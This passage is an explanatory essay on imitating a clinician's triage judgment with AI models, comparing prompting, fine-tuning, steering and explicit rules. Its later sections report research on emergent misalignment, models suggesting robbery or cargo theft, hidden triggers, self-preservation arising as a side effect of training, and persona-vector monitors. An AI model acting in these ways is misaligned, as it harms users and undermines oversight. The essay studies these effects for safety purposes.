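Developers can build separate controls into training. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) scores responses with a readable list of weighted criteria, changes a weight, selects new responses and fine-tunes a model on them. The weights for political lean and helpfulness gave largely separate control, but each new setting needs another round of training. *One Model for All* (2026) avoids this by training a model to take the weights along with each request, and gives examples with weights new to the model. Dr Rao could change a weight in such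 a model without retraining it, provided its training covered the consideration she cares about.

The explicit rule can be adjusted most precisely. Lowering the weight on dependants from 0.3 to 0.15 moves the switching point from ten to exactly five. The other weights and the language model stay the same, and restoring the old weight restores the old decisions. In tests by Adams and colleagues, a rule also worked better than a prompt when there were several attributes at once. But the hospital can adjust only the attributes that somebody has listed.

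### If Dr Rao changes her mind

Suppose Dr Rao decides that dependants should not count at all. How much work this makes depends on the method.

| Method | What the hospital must redo | Where the old rule might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Written profile | Rewrite one sentence | Old rulings or interview material still in the prompt |
| Few-shot examples | Remove or re-decide each ruling that dependants may have influenced | Rulings whose real reason nobody recorded |
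| Fine-tuning | Correct the rulings and train a new adapter | Cases unlike the corrected ones, if training continues from the old adapter |
| Activation steering | Find the strength at which dependants stop mattering | Other vectors that overlap with this one |
| Explicit rule | Set one weight to zero | The language model's scores for other attributes |

Deleting her preference about dependants from the profile may not be enough, because the model then returns to its own default, which may also favour parents. The new profile should state that dependants are to be given no weight. Steering has the same problem, since a strength of zero restores the model's original concern for dependants. The hospital might need a negative strength to remove it.

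When a rule changes, it is safer to discard the old fine-tuned adapter and train again from the original model, because further training on corrected cases would move the weights towards the new rule only as far as those cases require. Developers can also train the effect of a steering vector into a model's weights, as in *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), but switching off the vector would then no longer remove the behaviour.

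Any retraining also makes earlier calibration unreliable. After Jin and colleagues trained their steering network further, the setting that produced a sycophancy score of 60 on one model fell from 1.49 to 0.87. Anyone still using 1.49 would have got much more sycophancy than they wanted.

To confirm that the old rule is gone, the hospital could write pairs of cases that differ only in which of the two patients has children. The model should choose the same patient in both. Most of the pairs should be close calls, because a leftover preference for parents is most likely to change the choice there. Some should mention children only indirectly, such as by saying that a patient worries about missing the school run, since an adapter might have learned the new rule only for the word "dependants". If the choice stays the same in all of 300 such pairs, the true rate of change on similar cases is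 probably below 1%. The hospital should also repeat its earlier tests on survival and age, in case the correction changed those results too.

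## Whether the imitation holds on new kinds of decision

Suppose a hospital has a model that matches most of Dr Rao's rulings on who gets the last free bed. The hospital might then want to use the model to decide when to stop a patient's treatment, or to keep using the model for three years. Both would be distribution shifts. Four kinds of shift are likely, and each affects a different method most.

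| What changes | Example | Method most at risk | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| The topic | Stopping treatment instead of allocating a bed | Explicit rule | It has no weights for the new considerations |
| The format | A long discussion instead of one question | Written profile | The profile becomes a small part of a long text |
| The person | Dr Rao comes to care less about dependants | Fine-tuning | The weights blend old and new rulings and keep no dates |
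| The underlying model | The supplier replaces it | Activation steering | A vector fits only one model's activations |

The explicit rule at least fails visibly, because a formula based on survival and dependants gives no answer about whether to switch off a ventilator. A model with an adapter trained on her rulings on bed allocation will still produce an answer, which may not reflect her judgment at all.

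### Five hundred answers and nineteen new studies

Including information about a person in the prompt should help on new topics, since a preference such as "no weight to age" could apply to almost any decision. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and luxury goods, to people from the *Twin-2K-500* dataset, who had already answered about 500 questions. GPT-4.1 then answered the same new questions with each person's earlier answers in its prompt. Researchers often call such simulations digital twins.

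The study scored the model's predictions of 164 outcomes by accuracy and correlation. Accuracy gives partial credit for near misses. Correlation, calculated across people for each outcome, shows how well the model predicts which people will give higher answers than others.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
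| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The model's predictions were no more accurate with the 500 answers than with the 14 facts, but they correlated better with people's real answers, though 0.197 is still weak. Peng and colleagues explain the difference with an example of two people who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Given only demographics, a model might predict 3 for both. Given everything, it might predict 3 and 5. Both sets of predictions are off by one point for each person, but only the second puts the two people in the right order.

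A model that puts doctors in the right order is useful to a researcher comparing them. It is less useful to a patient if it correctly shows that Dr Rao cares more about dependants than her colleagues do but puts her switching point in the wrong place. But an error as regular as the one in the example would be easy to correct with a few of her rulings on the new topic.

Peng and colleagues also describe five distortions:

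- Insufficient individuation: the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model with no profile than to those of the real people.
- Stereotyping: the answers were closer still to those of a model given only demographics.
- Representation bias: twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
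- Ideological bias: twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of hiring algorithms.
- Hyper-rationality: twins knew facts that participants did not, and avoided common errors of judgment.

There was an exception to the twins' hyper-rationality. People tend to stick with a preselected option, and the twins did too in a well-known published experiment, but not in a newly designed one. They may have been repeating descriptions of the effect from the model's training data. A hospital that tested its model on textbook dilemmas could be misled in the same way.

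GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original answers did no better overall than ordinary GPT-4.1.

### Centaur and its critics

Fine-tuning on a much wider range of decisions might work better. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained an adapter for Llama 3.1 70B on 10.7 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model reads an experiment's instructions and a participant's choices so far, then predicts the next choice. It uses the same adapter for every participant.

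The researchers tested it on new participants and then on increasingly unfamiliar experiments. One replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. Another added a third option to a game where people choose between two sources of reward. The last tested logical reasoning, which the training data did not include. The table gives the prediction loss (lower is better).

| Test | Llama without this training | Centaur | Specialised psychological model |
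|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| New story | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Third option | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.92 | 1.65 | – |

Centaur did best every time, which is good evidence that training on choices can help beyond the original experiments. But Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that it was relying on patterns in the answers. On four tasks, they replaced the instructions with an instruction to output the letter J every time. Centaur still predicted the participants' real choices better than the specialised models did on all four. When the prompt contained only the list of earlier choices, it still beat the specialised models on two.

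Liu and Ding's conclusion that Centaur does not truly understand instructions seems too strong. The text still showed a participant who had not been pressing J every time, so the better prediction was that they would not follow the instruction to do so. Centaur also did worse under every altered condition than with the original text. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, thinks four tasks cannot refute the wider programme but do shift the burden of proof.

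In a broader test, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on the same data (*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*). Across 27 experiments, removing the instructions reduced the models' advantage over chance by only 16%. Hiding the content of what participants had seen, including the results of their choices, made the models perform worse than chance. The models were therefore using the details of each case, not just continuing a sequence of button presses.

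The same study found that much of the benefit of training disappeared on unfamiliar experiments. All 14 trained models beat the best untrained one on the kinds of experiment they were trained on, but only three did on 18 new experiments. Larger models did better on the new experiments, although size had hardly mattered on the familiar ones.

A more basic gap in this research, for Dr Rao, is that the data never follow one person from one experiment to another, so Centaur's success cannot show that an individual's way of deciding carries over. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on behavioural data often lag behind at predicting individuals.

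Chiron, a newer model, learns to predict a person's answers from that person's other material. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that its accuracy averaged 50.4% across 29 domains, compared with 41.8% for the best frontier model. The paper also reports that this ability carried over to four domains left out of Chiron's prediction training. But those domains were questionnaires much like the ones it had trained on, so this is weak evidence that the ability would carry over to a very different kind of decision.

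### Steering vectors away from home

A steering vector can also lose its effect on new material. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that the effect varies with the concept, the prompt's wording, the dataset and the layer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect varies widely even within a single dataset.

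In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), researchers built vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning acknowledge a cue in the prompt, then applied each vector to several sets of questions. The effect depended mainly on which questions they applied a vector to, and much less on the data they had built it from. Vectors from every source worked on one set of questions. For one of the models, that was the only set where steering worked consistently.

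A vector for dependants might therefore work on bed cases but have no effect on ventilator cases, and building it from better examples might not help. The hospital would have to test it on ventilator cases. The vectors in these studies steered general behaviours, so the results don't show how well a vector built from one person's decisions would transfer.

### From one question to a long exchange

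A change of format can matter as much as a change of topic. The interview-based simulations by Park and colleagues did fairly well on surveys but barely distinguished one person from another in games played for real money. Delegation also changes the format, because a model that has been deciding for Dr Rao for months may have mostly its own earlier rulings to work from, instead of the real ones it could use when it was only predicting her next ruling.

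*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can predict a person's choices well and still fail to act as they would. In one game, the first option pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds swap. Most players notice and switch. A model that always predicts the player will repeat their last choice will be right about nearly every move such a player makes, but if it plays the game itself, it will never switch.

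Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted the next move of a simple learning program better than the untrained Llama did, but when it played by itself, it adapted less to the swap, and in some runs not at all. In a second game, its play differed substantially from people's, whereas Binz and colleagues had found the two similar in the same kind of game. Although the evidence conflicts, the hospital should still have Dr Rao confirm the model's rulings before adding them to the file as examples, because later rulings could repeat an early mistake.

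Long conversations create a different problem, called persona drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Across 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, AI judges rated the student's symptoms every four turns. Inserting any of three kinds of text, up to five times per conversation, reduced the drift but did not eliminate it.

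| What the researchers inserted | Reduction in the rate of drift |
|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder | 22–27% |
| Full description again | 35–38% |
| Instruction naming the behaviours that had changed | 87% |

The researchers also cite earlier work in which models answered direct questions about their persona consistently but drifted from it in open conversation. Asking the model to recite Dr Rao's priorities would therefore be a poor check of the imitation. The study measured drift from the model's own early behaviour, not from a real student's, and did not test decisions.

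The subject of the conversation may matter more than its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports only slight drift from the default assistant persona in conversations about coding and writing, but much more in therapy-like and philosophical ones. In *ContextEcho*, however, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that 17 of 23 models drifted in long coding sessions. The drift often appeared early instead of building up, and one short inserted exchange reversed it in nearly every model they measured.

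A conversation with a frightened family is closer to therapy than to coding. The hospital can avoid most of the risk by starting a new conversation for each ruling, with the profile at the top, and talking to the family in a separate one.

### When the person changes

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a Dutch panel that surveys the same people year after year. It gave models people's answers from before 2023 and tested them on the same people's later answers. In the main test, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers when given no personal information, 50.7% when given background facts, and 53.1% when given a summary of the person's earlier answers plus the most relevant of those answers. The best result from any model was 53.6%.

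The simulations were better at reproducing the spread of answers across the whole group, especially on family, politics and religion. They did worst on questions that divided people and on people with unusual answers, which suggests that an imitation of Dr Rao may be less reliable on rulings where she disagrees with her colleagues. The study cannot show how much of the error came from people changing over time, because the earlier and later answers also came from different surveys.

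Putting the date in the prompt does not seem to help. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, simulated people who had answered surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic, and varied the date and the news in the prompt. For three of four models, accuracy changed by half a percentage point at most. The fourth did somewhat worse with past dates or invented events. The models usually recognised the dates and events but hardly used them. Adding "it is now 2029" to Dr Rao's profile is therefore unlikely to make a model's answers reflect how she has changed, and the model would need newer rulings for that.

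Patients' preferences also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only 70% of patients' preferences for end-of-life care were stable over time. If the choice is simply to accept or refuse a treatment, a model that copied the old answers perfectly would be wrong about 30% of the time. Part of that may be ordinary inconsistency rather than a change of mind, since participants in the interview study changed about a fifth of their survey answers within two weeks.

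When a person's views have changed, the model could follow either the older or the newer ones. We can ask Dr Rao again, but not an unconscious patient. If the aim is to predict the person's decisions, the model should follow whichever record predicts them best. In the Supreme Court study, giving recent opinions more weight made almost no difference. If the model decides on the person's behalf, predictive accuracy can't determine which views it should follow, because the person may have sincerely held both.

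There is more reason to follow a person's latest view than an earlier one, since people who have changed their minds for a reason no longer hold the old view. But a single recent remark may reflect fear or a bad night, so a reasonable default would be the latest view the person expressed on more than one occasion. Better still, people could choose in advance. Dr Rao might specify that her rulings expire after three years and that those from the end of a night shift don't count.

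Fine-tuning and the explicit rule can both phase out old rulings gradually by giving them less weight in the loss. If a ruling's weight halves every two years, one from four years ago counts a quarter as much as a new one. Rulings in a prompt can't be weighted this way. The hospital could date them, but the pandemic results give little reason to expect the model to make much use of the dates, so deleting the old rulings would be safer.

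### When the supplier replaces the model

The hospital would have to rebuild a steering vector or adapter for a new model, so it should keep the original rulings. It could copy a written profile to the new model in minutes, but that model may respond differently to the same words.

Zhang and Ma gave the same *Twin-2K-500* profiles to six models, whose average accuracy ranged only from 67.8% to 72.0%. But one model reproduced five of the 16 effects found in the human answers, and another reproduced 11. One such effect is choosing differently when the same options are reworded. Two successive versions of DeepSeek V3 were almost equally accurate (72.0% and 71.9%), but the share of simulated people who refused the dataset's risky vaccine rose from 1.3% to 9.4%, compared with 45% of real people.

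An average score can therefore hide a change in the decisions that matter. Before switching, the hospital should run both models on the same invented cases and have Dr Rao look at every case where they disagree. It should not assume that the newer model will imitate her better. Oh and Gobet chose to train models that had not been through the usual chatbot training, citing evidence that this training makes models less like people.

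### Holding out a whole kind of decision

Most tests hide some of a person's answers at random, so the hidden cases resemble the visible ones. Aguiar (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, used a harder test. The same people made choices about risk, waiting, losses, the value of things, and sharing with others. Aguiar hid all of one person's choices in one of these domains and had a model predict them from that person's choices in the other domains and from other people's choices.

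The model did better than predicting the median choice, and shuffling the visible choices among people removed that advantage. So something about how a person decides carried over from one domain to another. But this was a model for tabular data, not a language model, and it could learn from other people's answers in the hidden domain.

The same design would suit the proposed study of 200 doctors. Each doctor would make four kinds of decision: who gets a bed, when to stop treatment, which transfers to accept and which operations to postpone. Researchers would build each imitation from three kinds and test it on the fourth, repeating this until each kind had served as the test. They would run each method with the doctor's own record, with a colleague's, and with none.

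Suppose a method matches 66% of a doctor's hidden rulings when given no record of past rulings, 68% when given a colleague's record and 73% when given her own. Two of the seven points gained would come from seeing how doctors rule in general, and five from seeing how this doctor rules. If the explicit rule lacks a consideration needed to decide a case, it should pass the case to the doctor. The researchers should report how often that happens, along with the rule's accuracy on the remaining cases.

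Researchers should test the other shifts one at a time so they can tell which one caused a failure. They could place the same cases at the end of a long conversation, then separately swap the underlying model. A year later, the doctors would rule on new cases and rule again on some old ones. If a doctor contradicts her old rulings far more often than she did on a two-week retest, newer rulings would probably improve the imitation more than a better method would.

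## Unintended traits that come along with the profile

To follow Dr Rao's judgment in ventilator cases, a model has to infer things that aren't in her profile, and some of those inferences may be false. If it learns that she gives most weight to survival and none to age, it might infer that she is a strict utilitarian and start favouring nurses because they could go on to save other people. This would be trait leakage, because her profile doesn't include a preference for nurses.

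Anthropic's *The persona selection model* gives a likely explanation. To predict text well, a model must learn to simulate the people in it. The essay calls these simulated characters personas, and training the model to be an assistant mostly refines one of them. New examples of the assistant's behaviour are therefore also evidence of what sort of person it is, and the model adjusts its other behaviour to match.

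Suppose 10% of the doctors in a model's training text are strict utilitarians, and 80% of them ignore age, compared with 20% of the other doctors. Learning that a doctor ignores age then raises the probability that she is a strict utilitarian from 10% to about 31% (0.08 / 0.26). That is a sensible guess about a stranger, but it may be wrong about Dr Rao. Anthropic is confident that persona selection explains an important part of how assistants behave, but not that it explains everything.

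### A label in the prompt brings a stereotype

A model given a written profile tends to fill the gaps with a stereotype. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) gave models a librarian's identity and asked them to write code. The identity stopped Claude Opus from writing code in a fifth of cases, although nothing in it forbade programming. It had practically no effect on GPT-5.5. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) notes that two prompts with the same personality scores can produce different behaviour if one mentions "Machiavellianism" and the other "narcissism".

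Longer profiles reduce the problem but don't remove it. Even the best prompted simulations by Park and colleagues were more typical of people's demographic groups than the people themselves were. The hospital could leave out facts that don't affect Dr Rao's rulings, such as her religion or even her name.

Unintended traits that come from a prompt, at least, seem shallow. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin and examined the models' activations with a truth probe, a small classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones. Prompting changed what the models said but had little effect on what they represented internally as true.

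### Training can change the whole character

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong answers in many other fields. One model trained to give incorrect advice about car maintenance suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly.

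OpenAI traced the effect to a direction in GPT-4o's activations that is most active when the model processes quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding this direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. This is good evidence that training had strengthened a type of character, not just a specific bad behavior.

Owain Evans, who took part in the original research, gave a possible reason in an interview with Qureshi (2026). An assistant that sabotages Python code but is ethical about everything else would be a very odd character, and hardly any text describes one, so a generally malicious assistant is a more probable match for the same training data. Evans added that nobody has a full explanation.

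A model can pick up unintended traits even when its training data contains nothing bad. Evans's group fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless biographical details, such as a favourite composer and a favourite soup, that each fitted many people but together matched Adolf Hitler. The model then gave his name as its own and expressed his political views, even though the researchers had kept politics out of the data. They found a similar effect with US presidents, including some of the earliest.

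A few dozen facts about a famous person can therefore make a model draw on everything it learned about that person in training. Dr Rao isn't in any model's training data, but if her rulings resemble those of a well-known doctor or fictional character, the model could fill gaps in her profile with that figure's other opinions.

The new identity may also be less stable than it seems. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, repeated the biographical training on GPT-4.1. The model was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked "Who are you?" The researchers also asked various models 175 clear questions, 20 times each. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic nearly always took the same position each time they were asked a question, while narrowly fine-tuned models often contradicted themselves. An adapter trained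 only on 40 bed rulings would also be narrowly fine-tuned. Mixing ordinary data into the training restored normal consistency in the few models where the researchers tried it.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* that fine-tuning gives a model a character, a hidden variable that influences its answers on every subject. They fine-tuned two models on answers about health, careers or car maintenance written in an evil, sycophantic or fabricating style. Each character carried over to subjects outside its training data, though evil carried over less strongly than the other two. Training on evil answers caused far more misalignment than training on answers that were merely incorrect.

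Openly malicious examples should produce a more malicious model than mistaken ones, so that comparison is not surprising. Incorrect advice caused almost no misalignment in this study, which conflicts with OpenAI's results. A more useful finding for the hospital is that the evil models did about as well as before on a general knowledge test, so a test of that kind would not reveal a change in a model's character.

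Training on a person's answers doesn't always change the model so deeply. Sturgeon and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the voice of each historical figure. Their truth probe's scores are scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning raised the scores of the figures' mistaken beliefs by only 0.05, compared with a rise of 0.28 for false claims about historical atrocities in an emergently misaligned model. When a user asked "Are you sure?", the fine-tuned characters defended their mistaken beliefs 14% of the time. A more thorough form of character training raised this to 62% and shifted the probe's scores by 0.12. A lightly trained imitation of Dr Rao might therefore back down as soon as a relative objects, while training that makes it stand firm may also change other things.

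### Harmless traits leak too

The evidence on ordinary traits is more relevant to Dr Rao, who is not malicious. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) used system prompts, few-shot examples, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to strengthen 24 traits, one at a time, in three models. The other traits typically shifted by about a quarter as much as the intended one. The ratio was similar for every method, including prompting.

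These are some of the side effects of fine-tuning, averaged over the three models and measured roughly in standard deviations:

| Trait the researchers trained | Trait that also rose | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | 1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.84 |
| Willingness to take risks | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | 0.62 |
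| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | 0.57 |

Some of the change was unrelated to the trait, since models also shifted when Hunter and colleagues trained them on data meant to convey no particular trait. The Qwen model that Alibaba had already trained as an assistant refused fewer harmful requests and showed less care for the user. Across its training runs, it tended to move back towards its state before assistant training. Part of what looks like Dr Rao's character in an adapter could therefore be the original assistant training wearing off. The hospital could check this by training a second adapter on neutral text and seeing whether the same changes appear.

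The side effects of fine-tuning are hard to predict. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the actual side effects, while the side effects of a system prompt for the same trait had a correlation of 0.58. Before training an adapter, the hospital could therefore put Dr Rao's profile in a prompt and look for unwanted changes. The correlations come from one training run per trait, and the training examples never isolated a single trait completely.

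Fine-tuning can also make an imitation less consistent. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked models to play 100 different people and answer the same moral questions ten times as each of them. After harmless training on secure code, the models' consistency fell by 60% on average, which means repeated answers varied about two and a half times as much. Most answers that varied did so by only one point on a six-point scale, but a one-point difference could decide a close case between two patients. Training on insecure code reduced consistency by 75% and pushed answers towards the ends of the scale.

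If one model serves several doctors, the traits that come with Dr Rao's profile could also affect decisions made for her colleagues. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company unknowingly rewarded metaphors about creatures while training ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. As these mentions became more common under the personality during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it.

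*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The researchers fine-tuned two models on four behaviours, each under 15 different system prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the activations away from the model's default persona. The farther a prompt moved them, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two models. Behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts. Similarly, *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that models trained on stories about contrasting characters later behaved like whichever character was more like an assistant. The hospital should probably train the model on each doctor's rulings under a detailed, distinctive description rather than a generic prompt.

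### Predicting how far a trait will spread

A trait can also spread from one subject to another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject, such as medicine. They then counted how often the models did the same on other subjects, such as home repairs. For each pair of subjects, the results lay close to a line:

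Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) = *a* + *b* × Φ⁻¹(rate at home)

"Home" is the subject of the training data. The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The intercept (*a* = −0.5) and slope (*b* = 0.6) used in the table are invented.

| Rate at home | Probit at home | Probit elsewhere | Rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −0.99 | −1.10 | 14% |
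| 50% | 0 | −0.50 | 31% |
| 84% | 0.99 | 0.10 | 54% |
| 98% | 2.05 | 0.73 | 77% |

The five models mostly shared the same line for a given pair of subjects. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, it typically explained 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. There were exceptions, such as one pair of subjects for which one model had a slope of 0.16 while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. The hospital would therefore need to check the line on its own model.

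The researchers tried to limit the spread with regularization, which keeps changes to the weights small or simple. They used weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and low-rank adapters. Neither changed the slope much. Both restrict learning in general, without separating what the model learns about one subject from what it learns about how to behave. They reduced the spread mainly by weakening the trait in the domain where it was trained. In the example above, cutting the rate elsewhere from 54% to 31% would also cut the rate in that domain from 84% to 50%.

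A more targeted penalty can work. Zhao and colleagues penalised changes to the model's behaviour under a reference persona they wanted to preserve. In reinforcement learning, this cut cheating on tasks from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, while the model still became more accurate. Their method limits the spread of traits between prompts, but they did not test whether it limits spread between subjects.

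Training only the last three layers did reduce the slope for unsafe advice. On Qwen2.5 14B, the slope was lower than with full training for all ten pairs of subjects, by a median of 0.28. If the intercept in the example stayed the same, that reduction would lower the rate in other subjects from 54% to 43%. A lower slope does not help when the rate in the trained subject is below 50%, which fits the researchers' finding that the method helps only once the model has learned the trait well.

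Why this works is still unclear. Changes to early layers affect everything the later layers calculate, so they might alter general dispositions, while the last few layers can only adjust a mostly settled answer. However, steering produced the most unsafe answers at the middle layers, and its slope showed no consistent trend with depth. If broad dispositions simply belonged to the early layers, the effects of steering should have spread most widely there.

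Sycophancy was about as common on other subjects as on the one used in training, whichever layers the researchers trained. They suggest that it generalises more easily. One possible reason is that flattery takes much the same form in law as in medicine, while unsafe advice about drugs has little in common with unsafe advice about power tools. If the hospital trains a model on Dr Rao's reassuring letters to families, the model might also start reassuring junior doctors about bad plans.

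### Personality traits compared across three methods

Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, tried to strengthen each of the Big Five traits with few-shot prompts, adapters and steering. They also tested general knowledge and social bias. The text in the bias test does not give enough information to answer the questions, so any leaning towards one group is unjustified. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B.

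| Method | Average gain in the trait (0 to 1) | Average change in knowledge score | Changes in bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | 0.69 | −7 points | −2.7 to +7.3 |
| Adapter | 0.74 | −7 points | −14.3 to +22.3 |
| Steering | 0.39 | −26 points | −29.7 to +22.1 |

Steering towards conscientiousness raised the bias score by 22.1, which means more stereotyped answers. Steering towards agreeableness lowered it by 29.7, which means more answers that reverse the stereotype. A hospital that made its model more conscientious in this way might also change how the model treats patients from different groups.

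Handa and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that adapters reduce a model's abilities more than prompts do. Adapters and prompts caused the same average loss of knowledge on Gemma, and both caused a loss of one or two points on Llama 3 8B. On a test of practical tasks, adapters did worse than prompts on Gemma but better on Llama. The study's evidence against steering is limited because it tested steering only on Gemma and ran each benchmark once.

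None of the three methods raised openness by more than 0.24. Models are fairly open by default, and the vector for openness also captured conscientiousness. The researchers filtered out unclear examples and added a direct contrast between the two traits, but steering still raised openness by only 0.10.

In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), separating the Big Five vectors by removing their overlap made steering much weaker. Some overlap may also do little harm. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.60 between the vectors for nervousness and carelessness, yet steering towards nervousness raised carelessness only 18% as much as it raised nervousness. That is a single pair of traits, but it suggests that the hospital should test how the model treats young patients before trying to separate its vectors for youth and dependants.

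### Using persona vectors as monitors

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that developers can use such vectors to monitor traits as well as to change them. One way is to run the same prompts through the model before and after training and calculate:

Shift = (average activation after − average activation before) · *v* / |*v*|

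The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, and |*v*| is the vector's length. In the earlier example, the vector for caution was (3, −1). If training moves the average activation from (2, 2) to (2.6, 1.8), the shift towards caution is 0.63. If it moves to (2.2, 2.6) instead, the shift is 0, although the activation has moved just as far. Each vector can be used to measure only the trait it represents, so the hospital would need to decide in advance which traits to watch.

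There may be some warning of misalignment before training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on test questions could help predict how well aligned its answers would be after narrow fine-tuning.

It is less certain that a vector keeps its meaning as the model is trained further. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors taken early in a model's original training could still steer the finished model. But Sturgeon and colleagues found that emergent misalignment considerably rotated the direction that separates true statements from false ones. The hospital should therefore recalculate its vectors after training and check them against the model's answers.

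If a monitor detects an unwanted trait, the hospital could steer against it or train the model further. In OpenAI's tests, steering almost eliminated misalignment in a model trained on insecure code but was less effective on one trained on bad legal information. Further training on 120 examples of secure code reduced the first model's measured misalignment to 0%.

However, a model that passes a test may still have unwanted traits. Evans's group trained a model on a mixture of normal recipes and harmful seafood recipes. When asked how to make money, it gave sensible advice unless the question mentioned the maritime industry, in which case it suggested stealing cargo. In other experiments, corrective training hid misalignment in a similar way. The hospital should therefore include test questions that resemble the training cases, such as requests for advice on staffing an intensive-care unit.

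### How much spread Dr Rao would want

The reason to imitate Dr Rao is to have some of her priorities spread to new decisions. Her concern for dependants should carry over from allocating beds to allocating ventilators, but it should not affect the model's advice on drug doses. Training only the last layers might weaken both the wanted and the unwanted spread, but nobody appears to have tested this with a real person's priorities.

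When a model is used only to predict Dr Rao's decisions, its guesses about her character are useful if they make it more accurate. Hunter and colleagues found that correlations between traits in people partly predicted the side effects of fine-tuning (0.32), so some leakage may reflect real patterns in human character. But a model that makes decisions on Dr Rao's behalf also needs her authorisation. She has not authorised it to be strict with patients who miss appointments, even if most doctors who ignore age are also strict with those patients.

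An explicit rule largely avoids such guesses, because the language model that scores the patients doesn't need Dr Rao's profile, but the rule has no weights for ventilator cases. With the other methods, she could list the kinds of decision her profile should influence. The hospital would then write test cases of those kinds, where the model should match her rulings, and of other kinds, where it should answer as it did before it had her profile.

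## Whether an outsider can check what the model is following

Suppose the hospital's model gives the last bed to a mother of two instead of a man who would have gained slightly more from it. His family complains, and health inspectors want to know whether the model really followed Dr Rao's judgment. They have four things to find out:

- What decision profile did the hospital give the model?
- Does the model act on that profile?
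- Who changed the profile, and when?
- What was this one decision based on?

How hard each question is to answer depends on the method.

| Method | Profile supplied | Whether the model acts on it | Who changed it, and when | Basis of one decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written profile | Anyone can read it | Needs testing | Easy to log | Written reasoning, which may mislead |
| Few-shot examples | Readable, but nobody has stated the pattern | Needs testing | Easy to log | Remove rulings and see which ones change the answer |
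| Adapter | Unreadable without the training data | Needs testing | Needs a log of every training run | Retrain without certain rulings |
| Steering vector | Unreadable without the texts behind it | Needs testing | Needs a log of vectors and strengths | Switch steering off and compare |
| Explicit rule | Anyone can read it | Redo the sum, then check the scores | Easy to log | The scores and weights |

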